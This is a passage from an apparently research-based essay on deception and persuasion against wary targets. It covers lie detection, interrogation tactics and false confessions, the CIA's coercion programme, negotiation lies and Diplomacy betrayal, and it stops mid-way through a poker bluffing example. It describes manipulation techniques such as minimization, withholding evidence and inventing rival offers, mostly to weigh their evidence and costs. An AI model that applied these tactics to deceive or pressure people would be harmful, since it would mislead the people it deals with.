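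In *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticised the experiments. According to Levine and Blair's summary in *Accurate expert deception detection* (2018), the critics argued that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly, so the results did not demonstrate expertise. Levine and Blair reject this, arguing that high accuracy is possible when what people say is informative in its context and the questioner can encourage honest confessions. They say that real investigations often meet these conditions.

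Both positions are probably partly right. The most direct test would be to have novices interview the same kind of students. If novices with a list of good questions did as well as the agents, the skill would be in the questions. Buckley and Fränz (2016) ran a partial test in *Deception Detection*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They showed foreign military officers taped interviews about cheating that used different sets of questions. The officers became more accurate as the questions dealt more with the content and context of what had happened, and officers without relevant expertise did better than those with it. This suggests that good questions help whoever is listening, though the officers did not ask the questions.

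It is harder to say how far the results apply to a skilled manipulator. The students were untrained liars with little time to prepare. They had little to lose by confessing and had probably never faced an interrogator. The interviewers also knew almost everything about the situation except whether a student had looked at the answers. A fraudster with a rehearsed story about a company in another country has none of these disadvantages. The questioner may not know enough about the company to ask anything the fraudster can't answer, and the fraudster has no reason to confess when invited to. Pressure to confess is also risky, because outside the laboratory innocent people sometimes give in to it.

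Active questioning fits what people report about lies in everyday life. Bond and DePaulo describe research in which people who recalled discovering a lie rarely said that the liar's behaviour at the time had given it away. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. An employer who doubts a job applicant's degree will learn more by phoning the university than by watching the applicant's eyes.

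### Letting the liar commit to a story

Investigators who already have some evidence can use it to test what a suspect says. In this technique, called the strategic use of evidence, they mainly withhold what they know until the suspect has committed to a story.

Suppose the police have a recording of a man entering a storeroom shortly before a laptop disappeared from it. If the officer begins by mentioning the recording, a guilty man can say he went in to get paper. So the officer first asks him to describe his afternoon, and then asks whether he was near the storeroom. An innocent man who went in for paper will probably mention it, but a guilty man who doesn't know about the recording has good reason to leave the visit out or deny it. The officer then reveals the evidence a little at a time, perhaps starting with a witness who saw him in the corridor, and a man who lied has to either change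 his story or stick to one that the evidence contradicts.

Holding back evidence requires no skill at reading faces, but it takes discipline, because an officer with strong evidence will naturally want to use it at once. In a Swedish experiment, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those who hadn't. An American experiment with 59 law enforcement officers found a similar advantage but much lower accuracy, 65% with training and 43% without. The technique seems to help, but most police forces probably shouldn't expect accuracy as high as in the Swedish experiment.

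*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* compares early, gradual and late disclosure across the available experiments. Discussing its results, Brennen and Magnussen report that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence much more often when the interviewer revealed it late and gradually. They consider this by far the most promising method that people can use. They add that innocent suspects sometimes contradict the evidence too, presumably because they have forgotten something, so a contradiction justifies further investigation but doesn't prove guilt.

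The technique is weak against an informed opponent because it depends on the liar not knowing what the interviewer knows. When researchers made mock suspects aware that there might be evidence against them, the suspects became more forthcoming, which leaves the interviewer less to contradict. A liar who admits everything the police could plausibly prove, and lies only about the rest, is much harder to catch. The technique is also useless when there is no independent evidence, as with most passengers at an airport.

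Methods that analyse only the words of a statement avoid this requirement, but they make far more mistakes. Analysts using Criteria-Based Content Analysis, probably the most widely used of these methods, look for features that are supposed to be more common in accounts of real events, such as unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on an optimistic estimate of how well it works, an analyst who wants to catch 95% of lies will also reject 75% of true statements, and one who wants to reject only 1% of true statements will catch fewer than 9% of lies.

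The earlier example of 1,000 people, 50 of them liars, shows what these error rates mean in practice:

| Method | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of those flagged who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and listening | 24 | 370 | 6% |
| Content analysis, set to catch most lies | 48 | 712 | 6% |
| Content analysis, set to avoid false accusations | 4 | 10 | about 30% |
| Withholding evidence, at the Swedish trainees' accuracy | 43 | 142 | 23% |

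Even the Swedish trainees would be wrong about more than three-quarters of the people they flagged. Their judgments could be accurate enough to decide whom to investigate further, but they are far too unreliable to determine who is guilty.

### Machines

Software has so far judged statements somewhat more accurately than people, but not accurately enough to rely on. Brennen and Magnussen describe a 2015 program that correctly judged about 70% of videos from real trials, a much higher rate than that of people who watched the same clips. A program in a 2021 study reached 69% on written accounts of what people planned to do the following week, some of which were invented. When people were allowed to adjust or overrule its decisions, accuracy fell to chance, apparently because they replaced its somewhat informative judgments with their own impressions.

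Those programs are older than today's language models, which are far better with text in general but not necessarily better at detecting lies. In experiments published in 2025, language models that judged recorded interrogations called most of the speakers liars, so they caught most of the lies but wrongly accused most of the honest people. Their overall accuracy was not much better than chance.

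If the words and behaviour in a short statement contain little information about whether it is true, greater intelligence can't extract much more from them. An AI system could have a larger advantage in checking stories, since it can compare them with thousands of documents and remember every earlier version. Brennen and Magnussen expect automated methods to improve, but warn that people will learn to fool them. Even then, because liars are rare in the example, a program that was right about 90% of liars and 90% of honest people would flag 45 liars and 95 honest people, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent.

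### Spies who passed

Some spies have deceived intelligence agencies, which are unusually hard to fool because they employ professionals whose job is to suspect people and because they can question their staff repeatedly over many years.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then interprets the readings. Ames later said that his Soviet handlers had told him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. Although he earned a government salary, he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to investigate. Investigators eventually noticed that large deposits in his bank accounts followed his meetings with a Soviet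 diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, where she became a leading analyst on Cuba. She passed a polygraph in 1994. Two years later, after a colleague raised suspicions, a counterintelligence officer interviewed her and let the matter drop. The FBI arrested her in 2001, after investigators matched her records to what they knew about an unidentified Cuban agent, including a trip and a computer purchase.

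Like the stories of famous con artists, these cases can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other spies the screening caught early or deterred from applying. They do show that a liar doesn't need to get past every check, since an examiner may stop looking once someone has passed a test. In 2003, the US National Academies calculated that a polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also wrongly fail about 1,600 loyal ones.

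The CIA's experience in Cuba is harder to attribute to a few lucky liars. In 1987, Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and told the Americans that nearly all of the agents they thought they had recruited in Cuba were working for the Cuban government. There were dozens of them, and some had passed polygraphs. CIA officers had dealt with these people for years but didn't learn of the deception until Aspillaga told them.

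## How often do interrogators get a resisting person to talk?

Police get a confession or a damaging admission from roughly half of the suspects they question, even though suspects know who is questioning them and why. But the rate seems to depend largely on the evidence and on choices suspects make early on. Some of the people who confess are innocent.

Suspects are aware targets, but most of them know what the detective wants without knowing the detective's methods. They may not realise that sympathy can be a technique, or that the law usually allows American police to lie about the evidence.

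### Confession rates

In the 1990s, the American criminologist Richard Leo studied police interrogations, some live and some on videotape. He reports in *Miranda's Revenge* (1996) that 64% of the suspects questioned made incriminating statements, admissions or full confessions. Moston, Stephenson and Williamson collected questionnaires about 1,067 cases at nine London police stations. They report in *Effects of Case Characteristics on Suspect Behaviour During Police Questioning* (1992) that 42% of suspects made admissions. The two rates may be closer than they look, because Leo also counted statements that helped the police without amounting to an admission.

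Neither figure shows how many people the interrogators persuaded. Some suspects arrive ready to confess, and there is no control group of suspects whom the police only asked for their side of the story. The timing of confessions provides a clue. *Police Interrogation* (Stephenson and Moston, 1994) describes more than 1,000 London interviews in which few of the suspects who did not confess at first did so later.

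The success rate against people who resist depends heavily on when suspects confess. Suppose that 42 out of 100 suspects confess, 36 of them as soon as the detective puts the allegation to them. The detective then gets 6 of the 64 resisting suspects to confess, or about 9%. The figure of 36 is made up, but the rate is far below 42% whenever most confessions come at the start.

Moston and colleagues found that admissions depended mainly on the strength of the evidence, legal advice and the suspect's criminal history. About 10% of suspects confessed when detectives considered the evidence weak, compared with about 67% when they considered it strong. The obvious explanation is that strong evidence makes denial less useful. A burglar whose fingerprints are on the safe may gain more from showing remorse than from a story nobody will believe, and can work that out without a skilled interrogator.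 Moston and Engelberg (2011), in *The effects of evidence on the outcome of interviews with criminal suspects*, likewise call evidence the strongest predictor of a confession and describe the effect of police tactics as limited.

Fewer than 30% of the London suspects who had received legal advice confessed, compared with just over half of those who had not. A lawyer knows how interrogations work and can advise a client to say nothing until the police reveal their evidence, which gives even an inexperienced suspect some of the advantages of an informed one. The gap probably overstates the effect of legal advice, though, because suspects who already intend to deny everything may be more likely to ask for a lawyer.

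Moston and colleagues also concluded that questioning techniques had little or no effect. This seems to conflict with the reputation of great interrogators, but the evidence for their conclusion isn't very strong. Questionnaires are a crude measure of technique and could easily fail to distinguish a clumsy appeal to conscience from a skilful one. Leo found that detectives who used more tactics and questioned suspects for longer were more successful, although they may have persisted with suspects who seemed close to giving in.

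Detectives also choose their technique to suit the case. Stephenson and Moston found that they tended to be more accusatory when they had strong evidence. Accusation could therefore look effective in police records even if it had no effect, because detectives tended to use it more on suspects who already had more reason to confess.

### Why suspects talk after a warning

Since *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, the US Supreme Court has required police to tell suspects in custody that they have a right to remain silent and to have a lawyer, and that anything they say can be used against them in court. Perhaps no other setting requires such a clear warning to the target. A suspect who takes it seriously can prevent the interrogation.

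Most suspects don't resist talking. In Leo's study, 78% waived their rights and agreed to talk. *On the Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin, 2005) cites British studies that found a similar or higher rate. *The Miranda waiver literature* (Ferreira, Curran and Meissner, 2026) provides the most complete evidence, combining 29 studies covering 6,204 participants. It found that suspects waived their rights more often than they used them, rarely changed their minds once questioning had begun, and ran a significant risk of incriminating themselves.

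Leo sees interrogation as a confidence game, in which the detective wins the trust of someone with opposing interests. According to Kassin, this can begin with the warning about the suspect's rights. A detective might chat about football, express sympathy, and then present the warning as paperwork to get out of the way. The suspect hears the whole warning but gets the impression that it doesn't matter much.

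Detectives certainly do this, but it may not explain why so many suspects talk. Ferreira and colleagues found that how the police administered the warning had no apparent effect. A simpler explanation is that many suspects, particularly innocent ones, think talking is in their interest.

Kassin and Norwick (2004), in *Why People Waive Their Miranda Rights*, tested whether 72 people, some of whom had committed a mock theft of $100, would give up their right to silence. A "detective" asked each person to sign a waiver in a neutral, sympathetic or hostile manner. Of the innocent people, 81% signed, compared with 36% of the guilty. Even when the detective said he knew they had done it and didn't want to hear lies, 67% of the innocent people agreed to talk. The detective's manner had no significant effect on whether people signed.

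The guilty and innocent participants also gave different reasons for signing. Almost all the guilty people who signed said that refusing would have looked suspicious, or something similar. Most of the innocent people said they had done nothing wrong and had nothing to hide. They understood what the detective wanted, but they assumed he could tell they were innocent. That was a bad assumption, because police officers who judge truthfulness by watching and listening do barely better than chance.

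Kassin and Norwick tested only 72 people, none of whom faced prison. But Ferreira and colleagues also found that innocence increased the odds of a waiver across the studies they combined, so the result doesn't seem to be due to chance.

People who know police interrogation from experience resist more often than people who have only heard the warning about their rights. Leo found that suspects without a felony record were more likely to waive their rights than those with one, as did Ferreira and colleagues. A previous arrest made no apparent difference. Perhaps people learn to stay silent only after talking has hurt them, or perhaps a conviction is a better sign than an arrest of how much experience someone has with the police.

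### Getting a confession and getting the truth

Confession rates measure compliance, and innocent people can comply too. Levine has reported a comparison in which questioning with false evidence produced confessions 80% of the time and non-accusatory questioning 20%. The higher rate would be better if everyone questioned were guilty, but if they were innocent, it would mean more false confessions. Researchers therefore need to test interrogation methods on people whose guilt or innocence they already know.

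In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005), students solved logic problems alongside a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. They had to solve some of the problems alone. The partner asked students in the guilty group for help with one of these, and most gave her an answer. She never asked students in the innocent group.

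An experimenter then accused each student of sharing answers, without knowing which group the student was in. He said the professor was upset and might treat this as cheating, and asked for a signed confession. With some students he also used minimization, a common police tactic of making the offence seem less serious. He sympathised, offered excuses and suggested that cooperating was in their interest. He offered others a deal. If they signed, they would have to come back for another session without credit, but if they refused, the professor would come in and decide what to do with them.

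The table gives the results for 296 students. The last two columns, calculated from those results, show what share of confessions would be true if half the suspects were guilty and if only a fifth were.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | True confessions, if half are guilty | True confessions, if a fifth are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 88% | 66% |
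| Deal | 72% | 14% | 84% | 56% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 82% | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 67% | 34% |

Minimization alone raised the confession rate among guilty students by 35 percentage points, even though they all knew that the experimenter wanted a confession. Guilty students confessed far more often than innocent ones under every tactic, so a confession was always some evidence of guilt. But using both tactics together produced seven times as many false confessions as a plain request, and less than twice as many true ones.

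The last column matters because detectives sometimes interrogate people on little more than a hunch. When detectives wait for solid evidence, most of the people they question are guilty, so the confessions are more reliable. But if a detective brings in five people because they seemed nervous, and gets a confession using both tactics, that confession is probably false.

It is less clear how well these tactics would work in a murder case. The students risked an unpleasant conversation and perhaps an accusation of cheating. For some, signing may have been the sensible choice whether or not they were guilty, which is also why awareness didn't protect them much. A student who saw that the deal was meant to produce a signature still had to choose between another session and an angry professor. The researchers excluded 14 students who were highly suspicious about the study's real purpose, so the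 experiment can't show how people respond once they suspect that the whole accusation is staged.

The true confession rates of Russano's six experimenters ranged from about 64% to 82%, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters were young men following a script, not experienced interrogators, which suggests that much of their success came from the script.

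### Accusing suspects or asking for their account

Police training teaches two main approaches. In the accusatory approach, of which the Reid technique is the best-known example, the interrogator presumes the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. This can involve rejecting denials, exaggerating or inventing evidence, and playing down the crime or the suspect's blame for it (minimization). In the information-gathering approach, the interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then challenges it with evidence. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Norway use a version called PEACE.

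The psychologist Christian Meissner and colleagues compared these approaches in a 2012 review. In field studies, both led to more confessions than direct questioning (simply asking the person whether they did it). But according to the protocol for a later update, researchers in the field usually can't establish who is actually guilty.

The update, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), covers 29 experiments in which the researchers knew whether each participant was guilty. Most of the participants were American college students. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a confession are twice as high.

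Compared with direct questioning, information gathering multiplied the odds of a true confession by 2.4 and did not significantly change the odds of a false one. Accusatory methods tripled the odds of a false confession. They also produced fewer true confessions than information gathering, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In Russano's experiment, 46% of guilty students and 6% of innocent students confessed when they faced neither tactic. Applying the average odds ratios from Catlin and colleagues to these rates would give about 67% and 4% with information gathering, and about 53% and 16% with accusatory methods. By this estimate, an accusatory interrogator gets a few more true confessions than someone who just asks, and nearly three times as many false ones.

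Results vary widely around these averages. Minimization got far more than 53% of Russano's guilty students to confess. The evidence on information gathering is also limited, since only five experiments directly compare it with accusatory methods for true confessions. Catlin and colleagues found that false evidence did not reliably produce more true confessions than direct questioning, so an increase like the one in Levine's comparison is probably not typical.

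One possible reason is that a guilty person can sometimes tell that the evidence is false. A burglar who wore gloves knows the police are bluffing if they claim to have his fingerprints. An innocent person knows the evidence must be wrong but not how, and may start to think that a conviction is inevitable. In a 1996 experiment by Kassin and Kiechel, a researcher falsely accused people of crashing a computer by accidentally pressing a forbidden key, and 69% signed a confession. False evidence made people more likely to sign. However, most crimes are deliberate, and it is easier to doubt whether you pressed a key by accident than whether you did something deliberately.

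Real suspects also confess to serious crimes they did not commit. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the US National Registry of Exonerations had confessed, and 23% of those in homicide cases. In a newer European registry of 136 exonerations, 37% involved false confessions.

These percentages do not show how often confessions are false. The registries contain only people whom a court convicted and later cleared, so they leave out everyone whose innocence came to light before trial. Courts may also find it harder to clear someone who has confessed. Kassin and colleagues say that nobody knows the true rate. But the cases do show that an innocent person who knows the police want a confession cannot always withhold one.

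### Terrorism suspects

Some suspects are much more determined to resist than the average burglar. They may be protecting a cause or expecting a long sentence whatever they say, and some have been advised or trained on how to behave under questioning. British police record their interviews with terrorism suspects, and the psychologist Laurence Alison and colleagues got access to the recordings.

Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques (ORBIT) is a system for coding interviews with suspects. Coders watch an interview and rate how the interviewer behaves, how the suspect responds, and how much useful information the suspect provides. The resistance tactics they look for include complete silence, answering "no comment", claiming not to remember, and retracting earlier statements.

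ORBIT's idea of good interviewing comes partly from motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about change, such as heavy drinkers. The counsellor tries to draw out the drinker's own reasons for cutting down, without arguing. A police interviewer using the same approach might tell a suspect that only he knows why he bought the chemicals, that he has the right not to discuss it, and that the interviewer would like to understand. The interviewer is open about his aim, so the suspect has less hidden manipulation to detect.

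Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, studied 58 interrogators. Suspects tended to cooperate more when interrogators were respectful and used counselling skills from motivational interviewing, and more cooperative suspects gave more information. Suspects gave less information when interrogators were even slightly hostile or sarcastic. In a later study, which Medical Xpress (2020) describes, the team analysed individual skills in 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects. Suspects again engaged more and gave more information when interrogators used skills consistent with motivational interviewing.

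*Eliciting human intelligence* summarises other research by the group, in which suspects used fewer resistance tactics when interrogators treated them with respect, dignity and integrity. Being humble and asking the suspect for guidance worked in the first interview but not in the last, when respect and trust seemed to matter more.

This is the best field evidence on determined resisters, but interrogators weren't randomly assigned to be friendly or harsh. It is much easier to be warm towards a suspect who answers politely than towards one who turns his chair to the wall, so some of the correlation may reflect suspects affecting interrogators. The ratings also show only that suspects tended to give more information in interviews with more rapport, not what proportion of silent suspects a good interrogator can persuade to talk.

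Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rapport-building interrogation is more effective than torture* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a study based on interviews about past interrogations. The study also favoured rapport over coercion, though people's memories of what made someone talk may not be very reliable. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an American agency led by the FBI, funded a large research programme on interrogation. After reviewing that research and other relevant science, it concluded that non-coercive, rapport-based methods were the most effective for getting accurate information. Information gathering also did well in the laboratory experiments, where the researchers assigned the method.

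### The Scharff technique

Suspects who decide to talk can still hold back whatever matters most, but only if they know what the interrogator wants to find out. The interrogator can try to hide this.

Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War, was famous for getting resisting prisoners to talk. He was friendly and rarely pressed for answers. He told prisoners long, detailed stories about their own units, so they assumed he already knew almost everything and saw little point in keeping quiet. When he wanted to learn something, he made a claim that the prisoner could confirm or correct, instead of asking a question.

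In the best-known story, Scharff wanted to know why American fighters sometimes fired tracer bullets of a different colour. He mentioned to a pilot that it must be because of a chemical shortage. The pilot said it wasn't, and explained that the colour warned pilots they were running out of ammunition. The pilot knew he was talking to an enemy interrogator, but didn't realise he had told him something new.

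Like most stories about master manipulators, this one lacks a count of failures. But psychologists, notably Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues in Sweden, have tested Scharff's method. In a typical experiment, participants play an informant who knows some details of a planned attack and has reasons to reveal neither too little nor too much. Some face an interviewer who uses the method, and others answer direct questions.

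The Scharff interviewers generally got somewhat more new information. They were also better at hiding what they wanted to learn, and their informants tended to underestimate how much they had revealed. This may be more useful to an intelligence agency than the extra information, because informants can't warn anyone about what they don't know they revealed.

However, the participants in these experiments were willing to say something. The technique offers no obvious way to start a conversation with a suspect who answers "no comment" to everything. It also requires the interrogator to know a lot already, since a few wrong details could ruin the impression of knowing everything. It should be much weaker against someone who recognises it, because a prisoner who has heard of Scharff can let every claim pass without comment or falsely "correct" a true one.

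### Coercion

Coercion has often made people comply, but it can also produce false confessions. Kassin and colleagues cite the Salem witch trials of 1692, in which the authorities accused some 200 people of witchcraft and interrogated them, in some cases after stripping them, beating them or depriving them of sleep. Fifty-five people confessed, all falsely, and confessing was the best way to avoid being hanged.

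The main modern case is the CIA's programme of "enhanced interrogation" after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which included waterboarding, prolonged sleep deprivation and confinement in small boxes. In December 2014, the US Senate's intelligence committee published the summary of its investigation, which was based on the CIA's own records. The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way of getting intelligence or cooperation.

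According to the committee, the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39 of its 119 known detainees, and seven of the 39 produced no intelligence at all in CIA custody. The other 32 produced some, but not necessarily because of the techniques. Some detainees had given accurate information before the CIA used the techniques on them, and some made things up while being subjected to them. Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in the programme, identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September 11 attacks while FBI agents were questioning him, months before the CIA waterboarded him.

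The committee also examined 20 cases that the CIA had presented as successes, such as stopping a plot or capturing a terrorist. It found serious errors in all of them. In some, the detainee's information had no connection to the supposed success. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the harsh treatment.

The CIA accepted that it had made serious mistakes in running the programme, but rejected the conclusion about effectiveness. It maintained that detainees subjected to the techniques had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks, capture terrorists and save lives. It said nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information.

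*Psychological Perspectives on Interrogation* (2017) cites former vice president Dick Cheney and former CIA director Michael Hayden, who both said the techniques had produced intelligence that eventually led to Osama bin Laden. James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the programme, has also defended its effectiveness. The committee's critics objected that its staff had read millions of pages of documents without interviewing the CIA officers involved.

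As the CIA points out, there was no control group. This mainly weakens the claim that coercion was necessary, because anyone making that claim has to show that detainees would not have talked without it. The closest thing to a comparison is the order of events in the records, and in several of the most important cases the detainee talked before the coercion began.

Even if pain makes some people say more, interrogators have to work out which parts are true. Someone who wants the pain to stop has a reason to say whatever the interrogator seems to want to hear, whether or not they know anything. The interrogator can check a location or a phone number, but a confession or the name of an accomplice may be much harder to verify. If the person knows nothing and says so, the interrogator may mistake this for resistance and continue.

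## How much does skill gain a negotiator or bluffer?

Skilled negotiators do somewhat better than ordinary ones against opponents who expect tactics, but their gains are limited because the opponent can walk away. In a negotiation, both sides try to influence each other and either can usually leave, whereas in a police interview mostly one side is trying to influence the other. Hagglers and poker players know that the other person may be bluffing, so their results give some idea of how much skill helps against someone who is already wary.

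### The bargaining range

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle and would accept as little as $80, because a shop has offered that much. A buyer would pay up to $100, because a similar bicycle costs $100 elsewhere. Any price between these two walk-away prices is better for both of them than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to split $20. At $90, each gains $10. A very skilled seller might get $98 and an unskilled one $82. But even a very skilled seller won't get $101 from a buyer who knows what the bicycle is worth and where else to get one.

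To get more than $100, the seller has to change what the buyer believes about the bicycle or the alternatives. A buyer who thinks the other bicycle has already gone might pay $120. Hiding a defect works similarly. If the frame is cracked and an informed buyer would pay only $50, no price suits both sides, and the sale depends on the buyer not finding out about the crack.

A seller can also gain within the range by changing what the buyer believes about the seller's position. If the buyer believes that someone else has offered $95, the range seems to run from $95 to $100. Splitting the difference then gives $97.50, $7.50 more than before.

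*Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research by Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023), describes having an alternative deal as one of the greatest sources of power in a negotiation. Some of the benefit seems to be psychological, since people also do better after imagining an attractive alternative. The final price also often ends up close to the first offer, but a negotiator who opens without a good idea of the bargaining range may ask for too little, or for so much that the other side stops trusting them.

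### How much negotiators differ

Researchers long believed that it made little difference who was negotiating. *Negotiation*, a 2000 review, concluded that hundreds of studies of personality and demographic traits had explained little of negotiators' behavior.

Those studies could have missed real differences in skill by measuring the wrong traits. In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues checked directly whether the same people kept doing well. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, says they divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group in a different scenario each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

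That is a large share, but how much money skill earns also depends on how widely prices vary. Suppose prices for the bicycle have a standard deviation of $4. Even if the seller's skill alone accounted for 46% of the variation, a seller better than about 84% of others would average only about $2.70 more than a typical one.

A later experiment suggests that skill also depends on the opponent. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) had one twin negotiate with a member of another pair of twins while their siblings negotiated with each other elsewhere. The siblings served as nearly identical stand-ins, because two people can't negotiate the same deal twice as if they had never met. The particular pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did, so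 someone who regularly beats one colleague may have no special advantage over another.

It is also unclear what good negotiators have in common. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the available studies and found that all three traits helped predict results. But Boothby and colleagues report that the best single predictor was a positive mindset, meaning people considered negotiation appropriate and were confident in their ability. Cynical tactics did not predict performance, although many people fear that such tactics will win.

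### Professionals and novices

In the 1970s, Neil Rackham and John Carlisle observed professional negotiators whom both sides considered effective and compared them with average ones. Questions made up about 21% of the effective negotiators' behavior and 10% of the average negotiators'. This fits the evidence that asking people what they think works better than trying to imagine it, though it doesn't show how much money the negotiators gained by asking.

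Experience doesn't remove common biases. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students value a house after visiting it and reading an information pack. The asking price varied between packs. Both groups' valuations followed the asking price, but few of the agents mentioned it as one of their main considerations. But experts can notice some tactics that work on other people. Boothby and colleagues describe research in which a precise opening offer, such as $10,200 instead of $10,000, generally made a negotiator seem well informed but could make them look incompetent to an expert.

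Lascarides and Guhe (2018) compared experienced and inexperienced targets more directly in *Persuasion with Limited Sight*. They tested 49 players of *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which people trade resources but only one can win. Each player looked at a position and said what they wanted to build next. A rival then offered a trade that would take away a resource they needed for it. Sometimes the rival added a true remark about what else the trade would make possible, such as building a city.

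| Players | Accepted without the remark | Accepted with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 33% |
| Fewer than 15 previous games | 31% | 43% |
| At least 15 previous games | 14% | 27% |

Lascarides and Guhe conclude that the experienced players were easier to manipulate, because the remark doubled their acceptance rate. But the increase was nearly the same in both groups, at about 14 and 12 percentage points. Experienced players who heard the remark still accepted fewer of these trades than novices who didn't. So experience made people less willing to accept a bad trade but gave them little or no extra protection against the remark. Fifteen games is a low threshold for expertise, and the players made isolated decisions without finishing a game, so tournament players might do better.

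The remark may have worked partly because it gave players useful information. It was most effective when it pointed out an option that was hard to spot on the screen, and a player who had already considered that option had less reason to change plans. People who know they are being manipulated still can't safely ignore everything an opponent says, because some of it is true and relevant.

### Misjudging what the other side wants

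Negotiators often don't know the other side's priorities, even when both sides would gain from sharing them. Suppose an employer and a job applicant both want the job to start in June, but each assumes the other wants a different month. They compromise on August, which is worse for both.

*The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training* (Movius, 2008) lists the "fixed-pie" assumption, that one side's gain must be the other's loss, among the errors most negotiators make. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Leigh Thompson. In research she published with Reid Hastie in 1990, about two-thirds of negotiators began by assuming that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. In 1996, Thompson and Dennis Hrebec combined 32 experiments and found that negotiators failed to notice shared interests about half the time.

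Thinking harder about the other side can make a negotiation's outcome worse. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, describes an experiment in which groups of four represented fishing fleets that would all suffer if they caught too many cod. They discussed the problem for 25 minutes and then decided how much to catch. People who first considered what each of the others would think was fair trusted the others less and behaved more selfishly, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

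### Lies in negotiation

A negotiator who discovers a shared interest can exploit it by lying. In an example from Boothby and colleagues, a seller learns that the buyer of a house wants to complete the sale early. The seller wants this too, but claims to prefer a later date and offers to move it forward for a higher price. The buyer then pays more for a date the seller already wanted. The lie can backfire if the buyer politely accepts the later date.

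In a 1997 experiment by Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale, negotiators used this kind of lie in 28% of negotiations, and the lie improved their results. Other lies may be less common. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compares people with language models in a simulated sale, found that people invented a rival offer or other alternative only 3% of the time. The people consistently settled at about $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range, so most of them seem to have gained little from whatever tactics they used.

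Direct questions are a useful defence, but their wording matters. A seller can answer "What can you tell me about the car?" truthfully without mentioning a faulty gearbox. "What problems has it had?" is harder to evade, because the seller would have to lie to hide the fault. A wary buyer can also pay a mechanic to inspect the car, which doesn't depend on the seller's honesty.

There is little evidence on how often negotiators catch each other's lies, and the best figures come from a game. Boothby and colleagues complain that researchers who study deception in negotiation and those who study lie detection have largely ignored each other's work.

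### Lying in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. The game involves almost no luck, and players advance by privately forming alliances and breaking them when it suits them. Every experienced player expects to be betrayed at some point.

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from games between members of the Diplomacy community. Senders recorded whether each message was meant to be truthful, and recipients recorded whether it seemed truthful. Although the game is famous for treachery, only about 5% of the messages were lies, presumably because players who lie all the time soon lose their allies.

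One well-timed lie can do serious damage to the player who believes it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) gives the example of a player controlling France who believed Italy's false promise to move an army to Munich. France lost Burgundy to Germany, and then Marseilles.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports how often players caught such lies in games that mixed people with Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. The human players told each other 45 lies. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but only five of these were lies, so about 40 of the 45 escaped suspicion. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

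These numbers are small, and they probably understate how well players protected themselves, because someone who leaves an army on the border doesn't need to know which of a neighbour's promises is false. Still, people who had chosen to play a game about betrayal were hardly better than chance at identifying individual lies.

The players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages, compared with 7.1% of each other's, and they lied to Cicero more than to each other. Cicero still outplayed them, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes this to its strategy, since it was relatively weak at persuasion and deception. A player who chooses good moves can evidently win without earning much trust.

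### Bluffing in poker

In poker, we can calculate what a bluff is worth against opponents with different degrees of awareness. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Ben's hand beats only the worthless one. If Ann bets $100, Ben can fold and let her take the pot, or call, which means matching her bet to see her cards. If she doesn't bet, they compare hands.

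If Ben believes that Ann never bluffs, he folds whenever she bets. She can bet every time and always win the $100.

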